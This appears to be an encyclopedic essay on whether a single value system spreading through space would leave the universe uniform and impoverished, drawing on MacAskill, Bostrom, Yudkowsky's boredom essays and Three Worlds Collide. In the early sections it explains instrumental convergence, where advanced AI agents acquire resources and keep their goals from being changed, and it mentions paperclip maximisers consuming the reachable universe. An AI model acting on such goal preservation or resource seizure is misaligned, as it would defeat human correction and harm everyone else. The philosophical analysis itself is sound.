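# Value homogenisation through expansion: could one value system spread across the universe leave it impoverished?

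## The argument and the terms it uses

Value homogenisation through expansion is a concern in ethics and the study of the long-term future. The worry is that an agent that settles space to promote one set of values would fill the universe with minds that are nearly alike and feel only a few things, making the future worth far less than it could have been.

The members of a hypothetical collective are content, feeling warmth, calm and mild delight but almost nothing else. The collective settles the stars near its home, then the rest of its galaxy, then one galaxy after another for billions of years. Nobody suffers or wishes for anything different. A traveller crossing it would meet much the same mind, in much the same mood, from one end to the other.

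*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, treats a future of one life endlessly repeated as impoverished. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill reports that a number of his readers think such a future is the best one possible. He and these readers disagree about values, specifically whether uniformity is a loss even when every mind is happy. The concern also rests on a prediction that this kind of expansion would produce uniformity. Someone could share MacAskill's distaste for the uniform world and still think it very unlikely to come about.

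### The four steps

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Agents with many different goals have a reason to acquire resources, and so to expand into space.
2. An optimising agent uses what it acquires in whatever way its values rank highest.
3. If those values give no weight to variety, the highest-ranking use is one pattern, repeated.
4. A world of one repeated pattern is worth much less than a varied world of the same size.

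"Values" here means a value system, which is the set of things an agent treats as good for their own sake and the weight it gives each. An optimising agent is a person, a collective or a machine that uses its resources in whatever way ranks highest by its value system. Hardly anyone behaves like this for long, because people get tired, settle for enough and give way to their neighbours. Part of the question is whether a civilisation that can travel between galaxies would still do the same.

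The first step draws on the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012) put it forward in *The Superintelligent Will* for advanced artificial agents, though he also discusses how it applies to humans. He argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because mature technology can turn matter and energy into computers, living things, defences or spare copies of anything precious. An agent would need to launch only one successful self-replicating probe, which would build more probes from local material and send them onward, to gain a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there.

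When expansion requires so little sacrifice, even narrow goals favour it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still harvest distant stars to run computers that plan the planet's management and to strengthen its defences. Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, as long as the checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

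The thesis has limits, some of which Bostrom sets out himself. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily build probes, and a latecomer may find the galaxies already taken. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the thesis using decision theory and reaches a weaker conclusion. An agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires, but Gallow does not put the odds that it would seek resources above even. Step 1 is therefore safer as a claim about agents that always want more of something, such as happy minds, than as a claim about agents in general.

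Both authors expect agents to keep their goals. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent its future self from adopting different goals, since a changed self would do less for the present ones. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might alter its goals so that others can trust its promises. But where the reasoning holds, the expansion still serves the same values when the last probes land as it did when the first were launched.

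Values spreading from Earth could govern at most the reachable universe, the part that a civilisation starting here could in principle settle. This region is limited because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries remote galaxies away faster than any ship could follow. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why astronomers see no alien civilisations, estimate how much lies within range. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach matter out to about 4 billion light-years, and at 99 per cent of light speed to about 13 billion. The stars within the larger distance have a combined mass of nearly 10<sup>20</sup> suns. The total mass of all matter in that volume is roughly 70,000 times that of a single supercluster of galaxies.

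The same expansion eventually cuts the settlements off from one another, with typical clusters of galaxies becoming isolated after about 120 billion years. Sandberg and his co-authors point out that this matters more to some values than to others. If a civilisation prizes knowledge shared by all its members, galaxies that will drop out of contact are of little use to it. Far galaxies are as good as near ones for a civilisation that prizes the happiness of each mind, because that happiness doesn't depend on contact. So the contented collective, or anything like it, has more reason than most to keep expanding as far as it can.

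Step 2 is nearly true by definition, since an agent that did otherwise would not be optimising. As Sandberg and colleagues describe it, a civilisation whose goal was happiness would use its resources to make as many maximally happy minds as possible, with some trade-off between how many there were and how happy they were. One whose goal was knowledge would build computers and storage. The step rules out a civilisation that takes a thousand galaxies and then leaves most of them alone, or gives them to members with different tastes to use as they like.

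Step 3 follows if the value of each pattern simply adds up, because the pattern that yields the most value per unit of resources is then the best use of every further unit. The best-known example is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Hedonium need not have memories or friends, unless pleasure turns out to require them. The broader term "monoculture" means a world whose inhabitants are all copies, or near-copies, of one or a few kinds of mind. Its inhabitants could be full persons with long and interesting lives.

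The repeated pattern could be larger than a single mind. One commenter on MacAskill's reply observed that a good life may need relationships with people unlike oneself. If so, copying a single happy person would not be the best option, and the smallest unit worth repeating would be a community. The commenter found repeated copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than the original case. Step 3 would still hold, but step 4 would be weaker.

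Assessing step 4 requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, though not by itself of what anyone must do. The simplest is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. Step 4 is false on this view, because ten copies of a happy person add exactly as much wellbeing as ten different people who are equally happy. Variety matters only so far as it changes the total. According to Forethought, the other standard theories don't support step 4 either, since replacing a diverse world with copies of its happiest inhabitant would still be an improvement, whether judged by average wellbeing or by equality.

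Anyone who accepts step 4 therefore needs a further premise, usually that variety is valuable in the sense that, other things equal, a world of many different excellent lives is better than an equally large world of one excellent life repeated. This premise is too weak to support step 4, which requires the difference in value to be large. If variety improved a world by only one per cent, the premise would be true but the concern would be minor.

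### Values, minds and experiences

Homogenisation can mean fewer different values, fewer different minds or fewer different experiences. One can decline without the others, but writers easily shift from one meaning to another. The example of the contented collective makes this easier because it has little variety in any of the three.

A universe can contain many kinds of minds and still be governed by a single value system. Suppose one civilisation governs every galaxy and values creating a new kind of mind more than copying an old one. It will create many kinds, such as aquatic mathematicians and intelligences that take a century over a thought. These minds may even care about different things, but the civilisation's value system alone determines which minds exist.

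The reverse can happen without anybody intending it. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible, and who all converge on the same best life or a small set of best experiences. Settlers who disagree about religion and politics could likewise all pick the same design of mind because it takes the fewest resources to run. Many value systems would survive in such a world, but there would be very few kinds of mind.

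Variety of minds and variety of experiences can also occur separately. If a million copies of one woman lived in a million different cities, with different work and different friends, they would start with the same kind of mind but go on to have many different experiences. If a musician, a whale and a thinking machine were all kept in the same steady bliss, their very different minds would have identical experiences. A mind's emotional repertoire, the range of distinct emotions it can have, counts as part of experience. The members of a population can differ in body, memory and talent even when all of them have lost the capacity for grief.

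Anyone who values variety faces a choice about which of these should vary. Forethought's draft doesn't settle whether it should be whole lives or the experiences that make them up, but it leans towards experiences.

### Reasons to want variety

The most ambitious reason is that variety is good in itself, so a uniform universe lacks something even if no inhabitant ever notices. Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz all took up some form of this idea, prompted by the puzzle of why a perfect God would create so many kinds of being instead of only the best kind.

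Critics object to that last feature. *The Reified Referent* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two beings in sealed rooms who will never meet or learn of each other. In one world, the first being gets a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither being has any reason to want to switch. The post concludes that calling the mixed world "better" means inventing a spectator who looks into both rooms and likes the contrast. Even for readers who disagree, the example is a useful test of their own views because it removes learning, surprise and every other benefit of difference, so anyone who still prefers the mixed world values variety for its own sake.

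Anyone who doesn't value variety for its own sake may still want it because it is useful, and the same post allows that it may be. Different minds explore different things and catch one another's mistakes, whereas if all minds shared one design, they would all share its flaws. But an optimising agent that didn't value variety for its own sake would also see that it is useful, and would keep as much as its goals required. So usefulness is mainly a reason to doubt the prediction in step 3. It gives little support to step 4, and none in a civilisation that has nothing left to learn or fear.

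Variety can also serve as a hedge when we do not know what is good. If pleasure turns out to be only part of what matters, a universe of hedonium would contain that part and lack the rest, whereas a universe divided among several candidate goods would contain something of value whichever theory is right. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that a civilisation convinced of its values might still treat them as merely probable and leave room for others when settling space, especially if nobody can renegotiate the plan after launch. Hedging in this way means spreading resources across rival accounts of the good, so producing many varieties of the same pleasure would not help.

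Forethought's draft considers whether people prefer a varied world only because variety is useful or serves as a hedge, and claims that these reasons don't fully explain the preference. A reader who thinks they do can still worry about homogenisation, but should worry less as knowledge grows.

### Neighbouring concerns and the cases

The complaint against the contented collective is that its galaxies could have held something worth a great deal more, even though it fills them with minds that are glad to be alive. This differs from the fear of extinction and from the fear of a future full of minds whose lives are bad for them. One of Bostrom's examples is closer to extinction. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would fit the first three steps of the argument very well if it turned the galaxies into computers, but there might be nobody left to be happy or unhappy. People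 could therefore prevent both extinction and mass suffering and still end up with a monoculture. They could also accept every step of the argument and still choose the collective over an empty universe.

Seven cases bear on different steps. A civilisation that does not get bored isolates step 3, since it has nearly every human value except the one that resists repetition. The Super Happy People, aliens from a science-fiction story who keep only pleasant emotions, test step 4 for experiences by raising the question of whether a narrower range of emotions is a loss when what has gone is pain. The hive mind in the television series *Pluribus* spreads because it must, so it tests whether expansion depends on the reasoning in step 1. A universe filled with copies of the happiest mind isolates step 4, since the happiness is not in dispute, and the Saturation View is an attempt to turn that step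 into an exact theory. Expansion by many settlers removes the single agent that steps 1 and 2 assume, and tests whether uniformity, or lock-in (a state in which a value system has become durable enough to govern indefinitely), would still arise. One set of good values applied everywhere challenges the "if" in step 3, because values that deserve to be called good might already give variety enough weight.

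## A civilisation that does not get bored

According to step 3, an optimising agent will repeat one pattern if its values give no weight to variety. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), the American writer on artificial intelligence Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who might do this because they lack the human wish for novelty. Their whole civilisation could end up endlessly replaying one level of one video game, the most thrilling anyone had found, while machines without feelings did the tedious work of looking for a better game.

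The aliens might differ a good deal in body, memory and temperament, so their civilisation has lost variety of experiences but not necessarily variety of minds. They also have a good reason to replay the level, because nothing else they know of is as exciting and they don't value it less for having played it before.

Yudkowsky also imagines other aliens who do get bored, but by different things than we do. Some might count a game as new whenever its pixels changed shade slightly. They would find their lives varied, even though a human visitor would think they were all doing the same thing for ever. Others might get bored so easily that they would study one day in the life of one human and never look at the rest of us. Their civilisation would seem chaotic to us, because nobody in it would stick with a game long enough to play it well. Whether a civilisation repeats itself therefore depends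 partly on what one counts as "the same", and the aliens and their visitor could disagree about that while agreeing on every fact.

### What counts as repetition

In Yudkowsky's account, an activity is novel if it teaches you something you didn't already know. New colours don't make an old game level novel, because the player learns nothing from them. As it stands, the rule excludes too much, including activities like breathing that teach us nothing but that nobody wants to give up.

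He makes an exception for activities so basic that we can't avoid repeating them, such as breathing or cell division, on which more interesting activities depend. He makes another for activities so general that each includes an immense range of particular cases. Thinking is one of these, and it is also part of who the thinker is. If a physicist got bored of changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board, her boredom would be a mistake. Novelty is worth seeking between these two levels, for example in playing different games.

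Yudkowsky makes an exception for thinking to address his worry that a person who fully understood intelligence might find that every problem had become the same problem. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys its work because every game is different, until it gains the ability to watch its own program and sees the same few steps run for every move. He calls the worry a small, unreasonable fear, not a prediction. A mind that could edit itself could exempt that kind of self-knowledge from boredom, much as people already don't get bored of breathing. One commenter doubted that the problem would arise, since a musician who can analyse a Bach partita still enjoys it.

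Several other commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* preferred a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something that serves a further end. Someone playing Super Mario Brothers jumps thousands of times and tires of the game long before tiring of jumping. The rule has the advantage of covering both breathing and thinking, but it doesn't help with the aliens, who play the level for its own sake. It leaves open whether the things we want for their own sake should vary.

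Yudkowsky describes how boredom ought to work over the very long run. He expects that the boredom people actually feel responds to cruder signals, such as predictability and effort. The preference for new things is what matters to step 3, and a civilisation that kept it would look nothing like the aliens, even if it lost the unpleasant feeling.

### Searching and settling

Without that preference, an agent still has some reason to try new things. Suppose someone moves to a new town and eats out every night. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant is exploration, and going back to the best one so far is exploitation. The earlier they find a good restaurant, the more dinners it can improve, so it makes sense to explore early and then settle. A longer stay justifies more exploration because it leaves more dinners at which to use what they learn.

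Yudkowsky works through the same trade-off for a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it puts a lot of its resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make clips. Each further improvement is harder to find and worth less, so it gradually shifts resources from thinking to production, always using the best method found so far. The aliens' civilisation follows the same pattern, but it produces exciting experiences instead of paperclips.

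Yudkowsky gives no numbers. The model that follows is an original illustration, and neither he nor his critics should take the blame for it.

An agent has N units of resources. It can spend a unit on a trial, which reveals an experience whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After n trials it stops searching and spends the other N − n units repeating the best experience it has found, at one unit per repetition. On average, n random points divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point lies at n/(n + 1). One trial gives an expected best of 0.5, nine trials give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. The expected total value is the number of repetitions multiplied by their quality:

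V(n) = (N − n) × n/(n + 1)

Another trial improves every repetition slightly but leaves one fewer of them. To find the balance, write m for n + 1, which turns the formula into

V = N + 2 − m − (N + 1)/m

Here m is what the search costs, and (N + 1)/m is what the agent loses by settling for an experience that falls short of perfect. The two always multiply to N + 1, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens when m² = N + 1, which gives

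n = √(N + 1) − 1

| Units of resources | Trials | Share spent on trials | Expected quality of the best experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 999 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.999999 |

With a million units of resources, the agent makes about 999 trials and spends the remaining 99.9 per cent on one experience. The exact number of trials matters little. Making 99 or 9,999 would reduce the total by only about 0.8 per cent, and even 9,999 trials would leave 99 per cent of the resources for repetition.

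Expansion makes this worse. The share of resources that goes to trials is roughly 1/√N, so multiplying the resources by a hundred divides that share by ten. At a trillion units it is about one in a million. If one unit were one sun's worth of matter, the nearly 10<sup>20</sup> suns within reach of the fastest probes would reduce the share to about one in ten billion. A larger civilisation tries more experiences in total, but a randomly chosen moment in its history is more likely to be the repeated experience.

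### What the model leaves out

The model counts trials only as units used up, although someone presumably lives through them. Counting each trial's own quality, which averages 0.5, raises the best number of trials from 999 to about 1,413 for an agent with a million units, which is still less than 0.2% of the units. Yudkowsky points out that an agent may not need trials to explore, because abstract thought could be more efficient. The search might then add almost no experiences of its own.

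The ceiling on quality matters much more. Once the agent has found an experience of quality 0.999, no discovery can improve on it by more than a thousandth. Suppose instead that there were no ceiling, and that doubling a quality cut the chance of a trial beating it to a quarter. The quality of the best experience found would then grow roughly with the square root of the number of trials, and any large civilisation would do best to spend about a third of its resources on searching. The other two thirds would still go to copies of a single experience. It isn't obvious which assumption is closer to the truth. There may be a limit to how good an experience one unit of matter can support, but nobody knows where that limit lies or how quickly a search would approach it.

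The model also assumes an unchanging world with a fixed set of options. Restaurants close and new ones open, so the newcomer should never stop exploring entirely. A civilisation would have similar reasons to keep looking if it faced hostile neighbours or was running out of the materials its favourite game required. It is hard to say how strong these reasons would be after billions of years of research.

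Finally, the agent gives no value to novelty for its own sake. This omission is deliberate, since the aliens don't either.

### Would curiosity survive because it is useful?

Many of Yudkowsky's critics reject the assumption of a fixed world. They argue that an agent which kept doing the same thing would miss opportunities and get stuck, so almost any capable agent would acquire something like boredom, whatever its goals. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* called boredom a "universal instrumental value", meaning that nearly every agent would find it useful for achieving its goals. On this view, Yudkowsky's machine stops exploring only because he gave it a problem with nothing left to discover. An efficient searcher with most of its options still untried would avoid repeating the same ones.

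In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky responds to the argument that any mind indifferent to repetition would fail and die out. He accepts that agents explore, but denies that the usefulness of exploring would give them the human kind of boredom. Evolution may have given our ancestors a taste for novelty because it helped them find food and mates, but people now want novelty whether it helps or not, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An agent designed to explore efficiently would not need that taste. It would explore as much as its goals required and spend most of its time on the best option found so far.

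The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter says boredom disappears once the search is exhausted, and Yudkowsky's example is a civilisation that has nearly exhausted it. They differ over how soon that happens and whether what remains is a loss.

One commenter on *Value is Fragile* asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it had mastered molecular nanotechnology, fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. That seems a fair reply to anyone who expects the machine to do nothing interesting. Its first thousand years might fascinate an engineer. But it could still make identical paperclips, and it would turn most of the matter in its universe into them.

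Because curiosity is useful, those who search for new things will keep it, but others won't necessarily need it. A civilisation could staff a million research stations with restless, inventive minds that look for better games, while a trillion players only ever replay the current best one. Nearly all of its experiences would then be the same, however curious its researchers were. The argument would preserve variety in the mass-produced life only if the players also had to explore, perhaps because the civilisation couldn't separate research from enjoyment or needed everyone's help to meet new dangers.

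Competition could provide such a need. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's conclusion applied fully only to an artificial mind that became powerful so quickly that it had no rivals. The commenter argued that spiders and sea urchins seem untroubled by monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it, and that the animals that suffer tend to live longer and have more to learn. If rivals kept changing the environment, minds that stopped learning would lose. The evidence is thin, partly because the commenter took moving little as a sign that an animal doesn't mind boredom. Still, competing settlers would have a reason to keep minds that learn, though not to keep many kinds of mind, since they could copy whichever learner performed best.

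A commenter in the same discussion gave rough odds that other minds would have the human kind of boredom, rating the chance as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximiser. The commenter reasoned that brains commonly get used to a repeated stimulus, and that an evolved species might turn this into a moral value, as humans have. Another reader complained that the ratings came without enough argument, and they are better taken as opinion than as a forecast. If they are roughly right, though, a civilisation that evolved might avoid the aliens' fate more often than one built by a single-minded machine.

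### How much one missing trait could cost

Yudkowsky ranks boredom among the three most important human qualities, with sympathy and consciousness, though he admits that making any such list is a fool's errand. He thinks that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. *Value is Fragile* illustrates this with a mind that has almost every human value but does not dislike repetition. It replays one highly optimised experience for the rest of time, as far out into space as it can reach.

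Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out one value could do so much damage makes more sense if values multiply, so that a zero anywhere brings the total to zero. If they added up, a mind missing one of ten equally important values would still achieve nine tenths of what mattered. His other examples work in the same way. A mind might feel that it was making a great discovery without discovering anything, or make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that the latter is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. A commenter replied that "fragile" was the wrong word. If a tower stands on four large beams and falls when one is removed, each beam is clearly important, but that doesn't make the tower delicate.

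The repeated experience could contain love, friendship and a real discovery, because the mind still values all of these and has looked for the best combination. Many people would be glad to have it once. The whole future is nearly worthless only if the later repetitions add almost nothing, and *Value is Fragile* supports this more by appealing to readers' intuition than by argument. A reader who thinks that each repetition is worth as much as the first should conclude that the future has gone very well.

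A civilisation could sincerely like novelty and still fill its galaxies with one experience, if the liking were a little too weak to outweigh the difference in quality. The toy model can show this if it counts the quality of each trial as before and adds a bonus whenever an experience is new. With a bonus of 0.4, a typical new experience is worth 0.9, only slightly less than the best old one. An agent with a million units would still make only about 3,161 trials and use 99.7 per cent of its resources on repetition. With a bonus of 0.5, it would never repeat anything. Human tastes probably don't switch so abruptly between repetition and novelty, since pleasures fade with repetition and recover after a break. One commenter suggested that strawberries every six months might never become much less enjoyable.

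Boredom as strong as a human's could also fail to prevent a monoculture, because it responds only to repetition within one's own life. Suppose a civilisation designs an excellent life of ten thousand years, full of new subjects, new friends and hard problems, and then creates a trillion people who each live exactly that life. Nobody repeats a day, and each person makes the great discovery for the first time, as far as they know. Everyone keeps learning things they didn't already know, so by that test nobody has any reason to be bored. Preventing this monoculture would take a preference for variety across lives, which is different from disliking repetition in one's own. Yudkowsky's example doesn't separate the two, because his aliens repeat themselves both individually and collectively.

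### Is it only Yudkowsky who would mind?

The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom* whether it described the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, sex and status. They want a new car or a promotion, he wrote, because new things signal status, not because they expect to learn anything.

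A reply in the thread asked whether these people eat the same food every day, or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. A successful year has far more variety than one level of one game, even if it looks much like the last year from a distance. Another commenter divided players into those who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the latest Final Fantasy. Someone answered that racing against friends adds the complexity of other people, so even the contented Mario Kart player may be getting more novelty than it seems.

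Hanson's objection weakens the definition of novelty more than it weakens the example. If people enjoy a new car without learning from it, then "teaches you something" is too narrow an account of the novelty they want. People also probably differ widely in how much novelty they want. But none of the lives he describes is close to replaying a single experience for ever, so they are weak evidence that most people would be content to do so.

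The commenter who raised Mario Kart also saw a question of fairness in whether fans of complex games and fans of a simple game should split resources equally. Ever more complex games might require ever more resources, whereas fans of the simple game could play for much longer with the same amount. An optimising agent that valued only total enjoyment would create more people who like the simple game. A civilisation that began with varied human tastes could become much like the aliens in this way, without anyone having to give up their own capacity for boredom.

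### A loss to whom?

None of the aliens feels that anything is missing or wishes for another game, and they might find the human objection puzzling if they heard it. So in what sense have they lost anything?

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the aliens have made a mistake. He rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice that its goals were wrong and rewrite them, because a mind can only judge one set of goals to be better than another by the values it already holds. Humans likewise use human values when they judge the aliens' future to be poor, which he thinks is unavoidable and nothing to be embarrassed about. People who say they would welcome any strange future are usually picturing a varied one, and a fondness for varied and surprising futures is itself a human value that most possible minds would not share.

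Hanson disagreed with the conclusion of *Value is Fragile* and asked whether, if it were true, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. This answer is consistent, but it gives people who don't already share that judgement no reason to accept it. In another comment, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's intuitions about desirable futures differed greatly from those of many readers, and probably even more from those of humanity as a whole. He wanted Yudkowsky to defend them with arguments that engaged with moral philosophy rather than offer a wish list.

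The disagreement depends on whether a future can be worse without being worse for anyone in it. A reader who thinks it can't, as with the two sealed rooms whose occupants never meet, has no reason to object to the aliens' future. One commenter agreed and saw no reason to avoid a universe of pure bliss once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering. Readers who disagree can regret the aliens' future, but they shouldn't present that regret as concern for the aliens.

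People who get bored now and could remove the trait from themselves are in a different position, because they would be giving up something they currently value. Boredom hurts, so they might be tempted. *Against Against Boredom*, a later post, gives a reason to hesitate by comparing boredom to simulated annealing, a method of searching for the best solution to a problem by deliberately accepting some worse ones along the way. A search that only moves uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one behind it. Boredom similarly drives people out of a pleasant rut. Without it, a person might stay there in endless bliss and never learn what else was possible.

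The comparison supports keeping boredom for now, but perhaps not for ever. Simulated annealing accepts fewer bad moves as the search goes on, and almost none by the end. A civilisation that followed the method would phase boredom out once it was confident it had found the highest mountain. In the discussion around the post, one participant argued that removing boredom would serve people's feelings at the expense of their wellbeing, and that nobody should remove it before understanding what it is for. The other agreed about waiting, and didn't propose removing it as soon as the technology existed.

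Neither had to choose between keeping the misery and becoming like the aliens. People often travel to new places without first becoming miserable at home. A civilisation could remove the pain of boredom and still choose games it hadn't tried, as long as it kept its liking for new things.

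## The Super Happy People: a species that keeps only pleasant emotions

In his novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a species that has cured itself of pain. They call themselves the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. Unlike the game-playing aliens, who lack the human taste for novelty, they still explore and make discoveries. If they filled the reachable universe, nobody in it would hurt. According to step 4, that universe could still be worth much less than a more varied one. The case tests whether this is plausible when the missing element is unpleasant feelings.

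Three species meet in the story near a star that has just flared up. The humans live for centuries and have solved most of their social problems, but they still feel pain. The Babyeaters are crystalline creatures who have about a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them alive, once the children are old enough to talk and beg them to stop. They consider this the noblest thing they do. The Super Happies arrive last and are about as horrified by the humans as the humans are by the Babyeaters.

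Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to illustrate points in naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral claims are about without appealing to the supernatural. All three species reason carefully and mostly mean well, yet they want incompatible things.

### How the Super Happies live

The chapter *The Super Happy People* introduces the aliens as writhing blobs who talk by having sex. The human crew work out that the aliens probably store genes and thoughts in the same chemical form, so sex passes on both. One of the crew later suspects that every Super Happy carries the memories of the species' greatest scientists. If so, their minds are probably more alike than human minds, though they remain separate people, unlike the merged mind in *Pluribus*.

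Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, explains that once her people had the technology, they eliminated the causes of suffering among themselves, including bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. They then worked to intensify their pleasures, including childbirth, which they enjoy so much that they like to prolong it. They have no crime or war. For reasons unrelated to pain, they also never say anything they don't believe, so they have no fiction, modesty or jokes.

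The Super Happy People can still be miserable. The first of them to speak to the humans crossed space hoping to find love, and he weeps when he learns that humans don't share thoughts during sex. Most of his crew then collapse on learning about the Babyeater children, because Super Happies feel whatever others feel. The Lady says they never expected to meet a species that could travel between stars but hadn't cured its own suffering, so they saw no need to exclude pain from their sympathy. They can therefore feel more emotions than they do at home, where sympathy never hurts because nobody is suffering.

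They also have at least one emotion that humans lack. It accompanies the sharing of thoughts, and the translation software renders it only as "untranslatable 2". So their emotions aren't just the human ones with the painful ones removed.

Early in their history, some Super Happies gave up happiness and suppressed their emotions so that they could help others more skilfully. The rest forced them back to normal. The Lady belongs to the kiritsugu, a tradition descended from these people, and takes command with two of her sisters when the ordinary crew can't function. A ship crewed only by typical Super Happies would have been helpless, so the species benefits from the kind of unusual mind it once suppressed. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter with the negotiations, suggested that humans could exploit this weakness by threatening to hurt themselves unless they got a better deal.

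### How fast they spread

The humans estimate that the Super Happies think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans and have been in space for perhaps twenty years. The Super Happies' ship uses dust and energy from the exploded star to grow by 2 per cent an hour, so it can split in two every 35 hours.

The Lady says that if a child anywhere is in pain and calls for it to stop, her people will answer even if it takes 65,536 ships. One ship could become that many in sixteen doublings, which would take a little over three weeks at the rate the humans observed. Growth would slow once the dust ran out, and the humans don't know how quickly the Super Happies themselves reproduce. But the Super Happies can probably run a ship with only three people, so a shortage of crew wouldn't limit them for long.

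The Super Happy People travel because they want company, and once they find someone in pain they want to help. This differs from the reason for expansion given in step 1, that resources help with almost any goal. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* pointed out that the species didn't know about humanity until that day and could have avoided sharing anyone's pain by not looking for it. But in reply to a different objection, the Lady says that if her people met a species they couldn't cure, they would stop feeling its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead. This suggests that avoiding their own discomfort isn't their aim.

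A civilisation like this has a reason to visit every inhabited world and change whoever lives there. The contented collective made the universe uniform by filling empty galaxies with its own kind, whereas the Super Happies would also do so by removing unpleasant emotions from the other species they meet.

### The bargain

The Lady proposes that all three species change their values until each finds the others acceptable, with compensation for whatever they give up.

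| Species | Would give up | Would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they become sentient; the Super Happies' version of love |
| Babyeaters | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who run away and protest but don't become self-aware until after the hunt |
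| Super Happies | Their preference for simple pleasures | More complex pleasures, a sense of humour and art that humans like; eating infants on the same terms as humans |

The Super Happies don't just impose their own way of life. Akon, the human ship's commander, notices that they are offering humans more than humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters. But they don't treat the offer as optional. They expect to change the Babyeaters by force, and when the Babyeaters refuse, the Super Happies destroy their ship.

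The bargain would make the Super Happies' lives more varied, since they would gain jokes and art and learn to enjoy more complicated things. It would also replace three value systems with something close to one. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* asked what would happen if the Super Happies met one species after another and each changed the Super Happies' values in the same direction. With each meeting, there would be fewer separate value systems, but the shared one would gain more content. The result could be a universe with one value system and many kinds of experience, unlike the monoculture in step 3. However, the Super Happies will accept more complex pleasures only if their total pleasure doesn't fall significantly, so a new species could add variety only where doing so reduced happiness very little.

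Another commenter thought that universal agreement on one set of values would be bad even by the standard of those values. If everyone wore blue jeans, drank Coke and listened to rock and roll, their grandchildren would enjoy life less, even if they still loved all three, because nobody would be left to create anything different. This argument treats variety as a means to enjoyment, and it applies to the Super Happies only if their new arts depend on contact with outsiders.

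### Two endings

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. He published the one he calls normal on 4 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a later repost for discussion. In it, humanity accepts the aliens' terms. A quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms. Many people on Earth do the same, and some parents kill their children first. While waiting for the alien ships, Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more. He then lives happily ever after.

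In the other ending, an adviser responsible for the crew's sanity drugs Akon and takes over. He has the ship return to Huygens, the human colony that connects Earth to the aliens, and blow up its star to close the route. Fifteen billion people live there and have less than four hours to leave. The Super Happies can still reach the Babyeaters and save their children. Shortly before the explosion, the pilot sends humanity a last message: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

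Yudkowsky said the second ending would become the true one only if a reader thought of it in time. One reader did, and proposed blowing up Huygens' star because this would protect humanity without abandoning the Babyeater children.

The deaths in both endings are a poor guide to whether losing pain would be terrible, though they make it seem so. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took that as a sign of manipulation. Other readers would have accepted the loss of pain. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* didn't want a galaxy filled with mere "happiness counters" but was willing to become one of the aliens, noting that they learn and grow.

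### What would be missing

People can reject the bargain for reasons unrelated to emotional variety. The Super Happies back it with force, and it involves eating infants and changing people who already exist. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* considered such a large change murder, even if the new person was perfectly healthy, and another asked whether it would also count as a birth.

These objections don't apply to a universe that the Super Happies settle without meeting anyone. Its inhabitants are born unable to feel pain and never miss it. If that universe is still impoverished, it must be because of what its inhabitants don't feel or can't do.

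Bodily pain is probably the easiest item to give up. The Lady points out that children in pain don't think about what it means and only want it to stop. But pain warns people about injuries. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* mentioned leprosy and congenital insensitivity to pain, conditions in which minor wounds become serious because people can't feel some or all of their injuries. A painless species would need another warning system, which the Super Happies presumably have, since they have survived.

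Embarrassment is harder to separate from things people value. It makes people aware that they have behaved badly or foolishly in front of someone whose opinion matters to them. A person could notice this calmly and apologise, but many of us would wonder whether somebody who had never felt embarrassed really cared.

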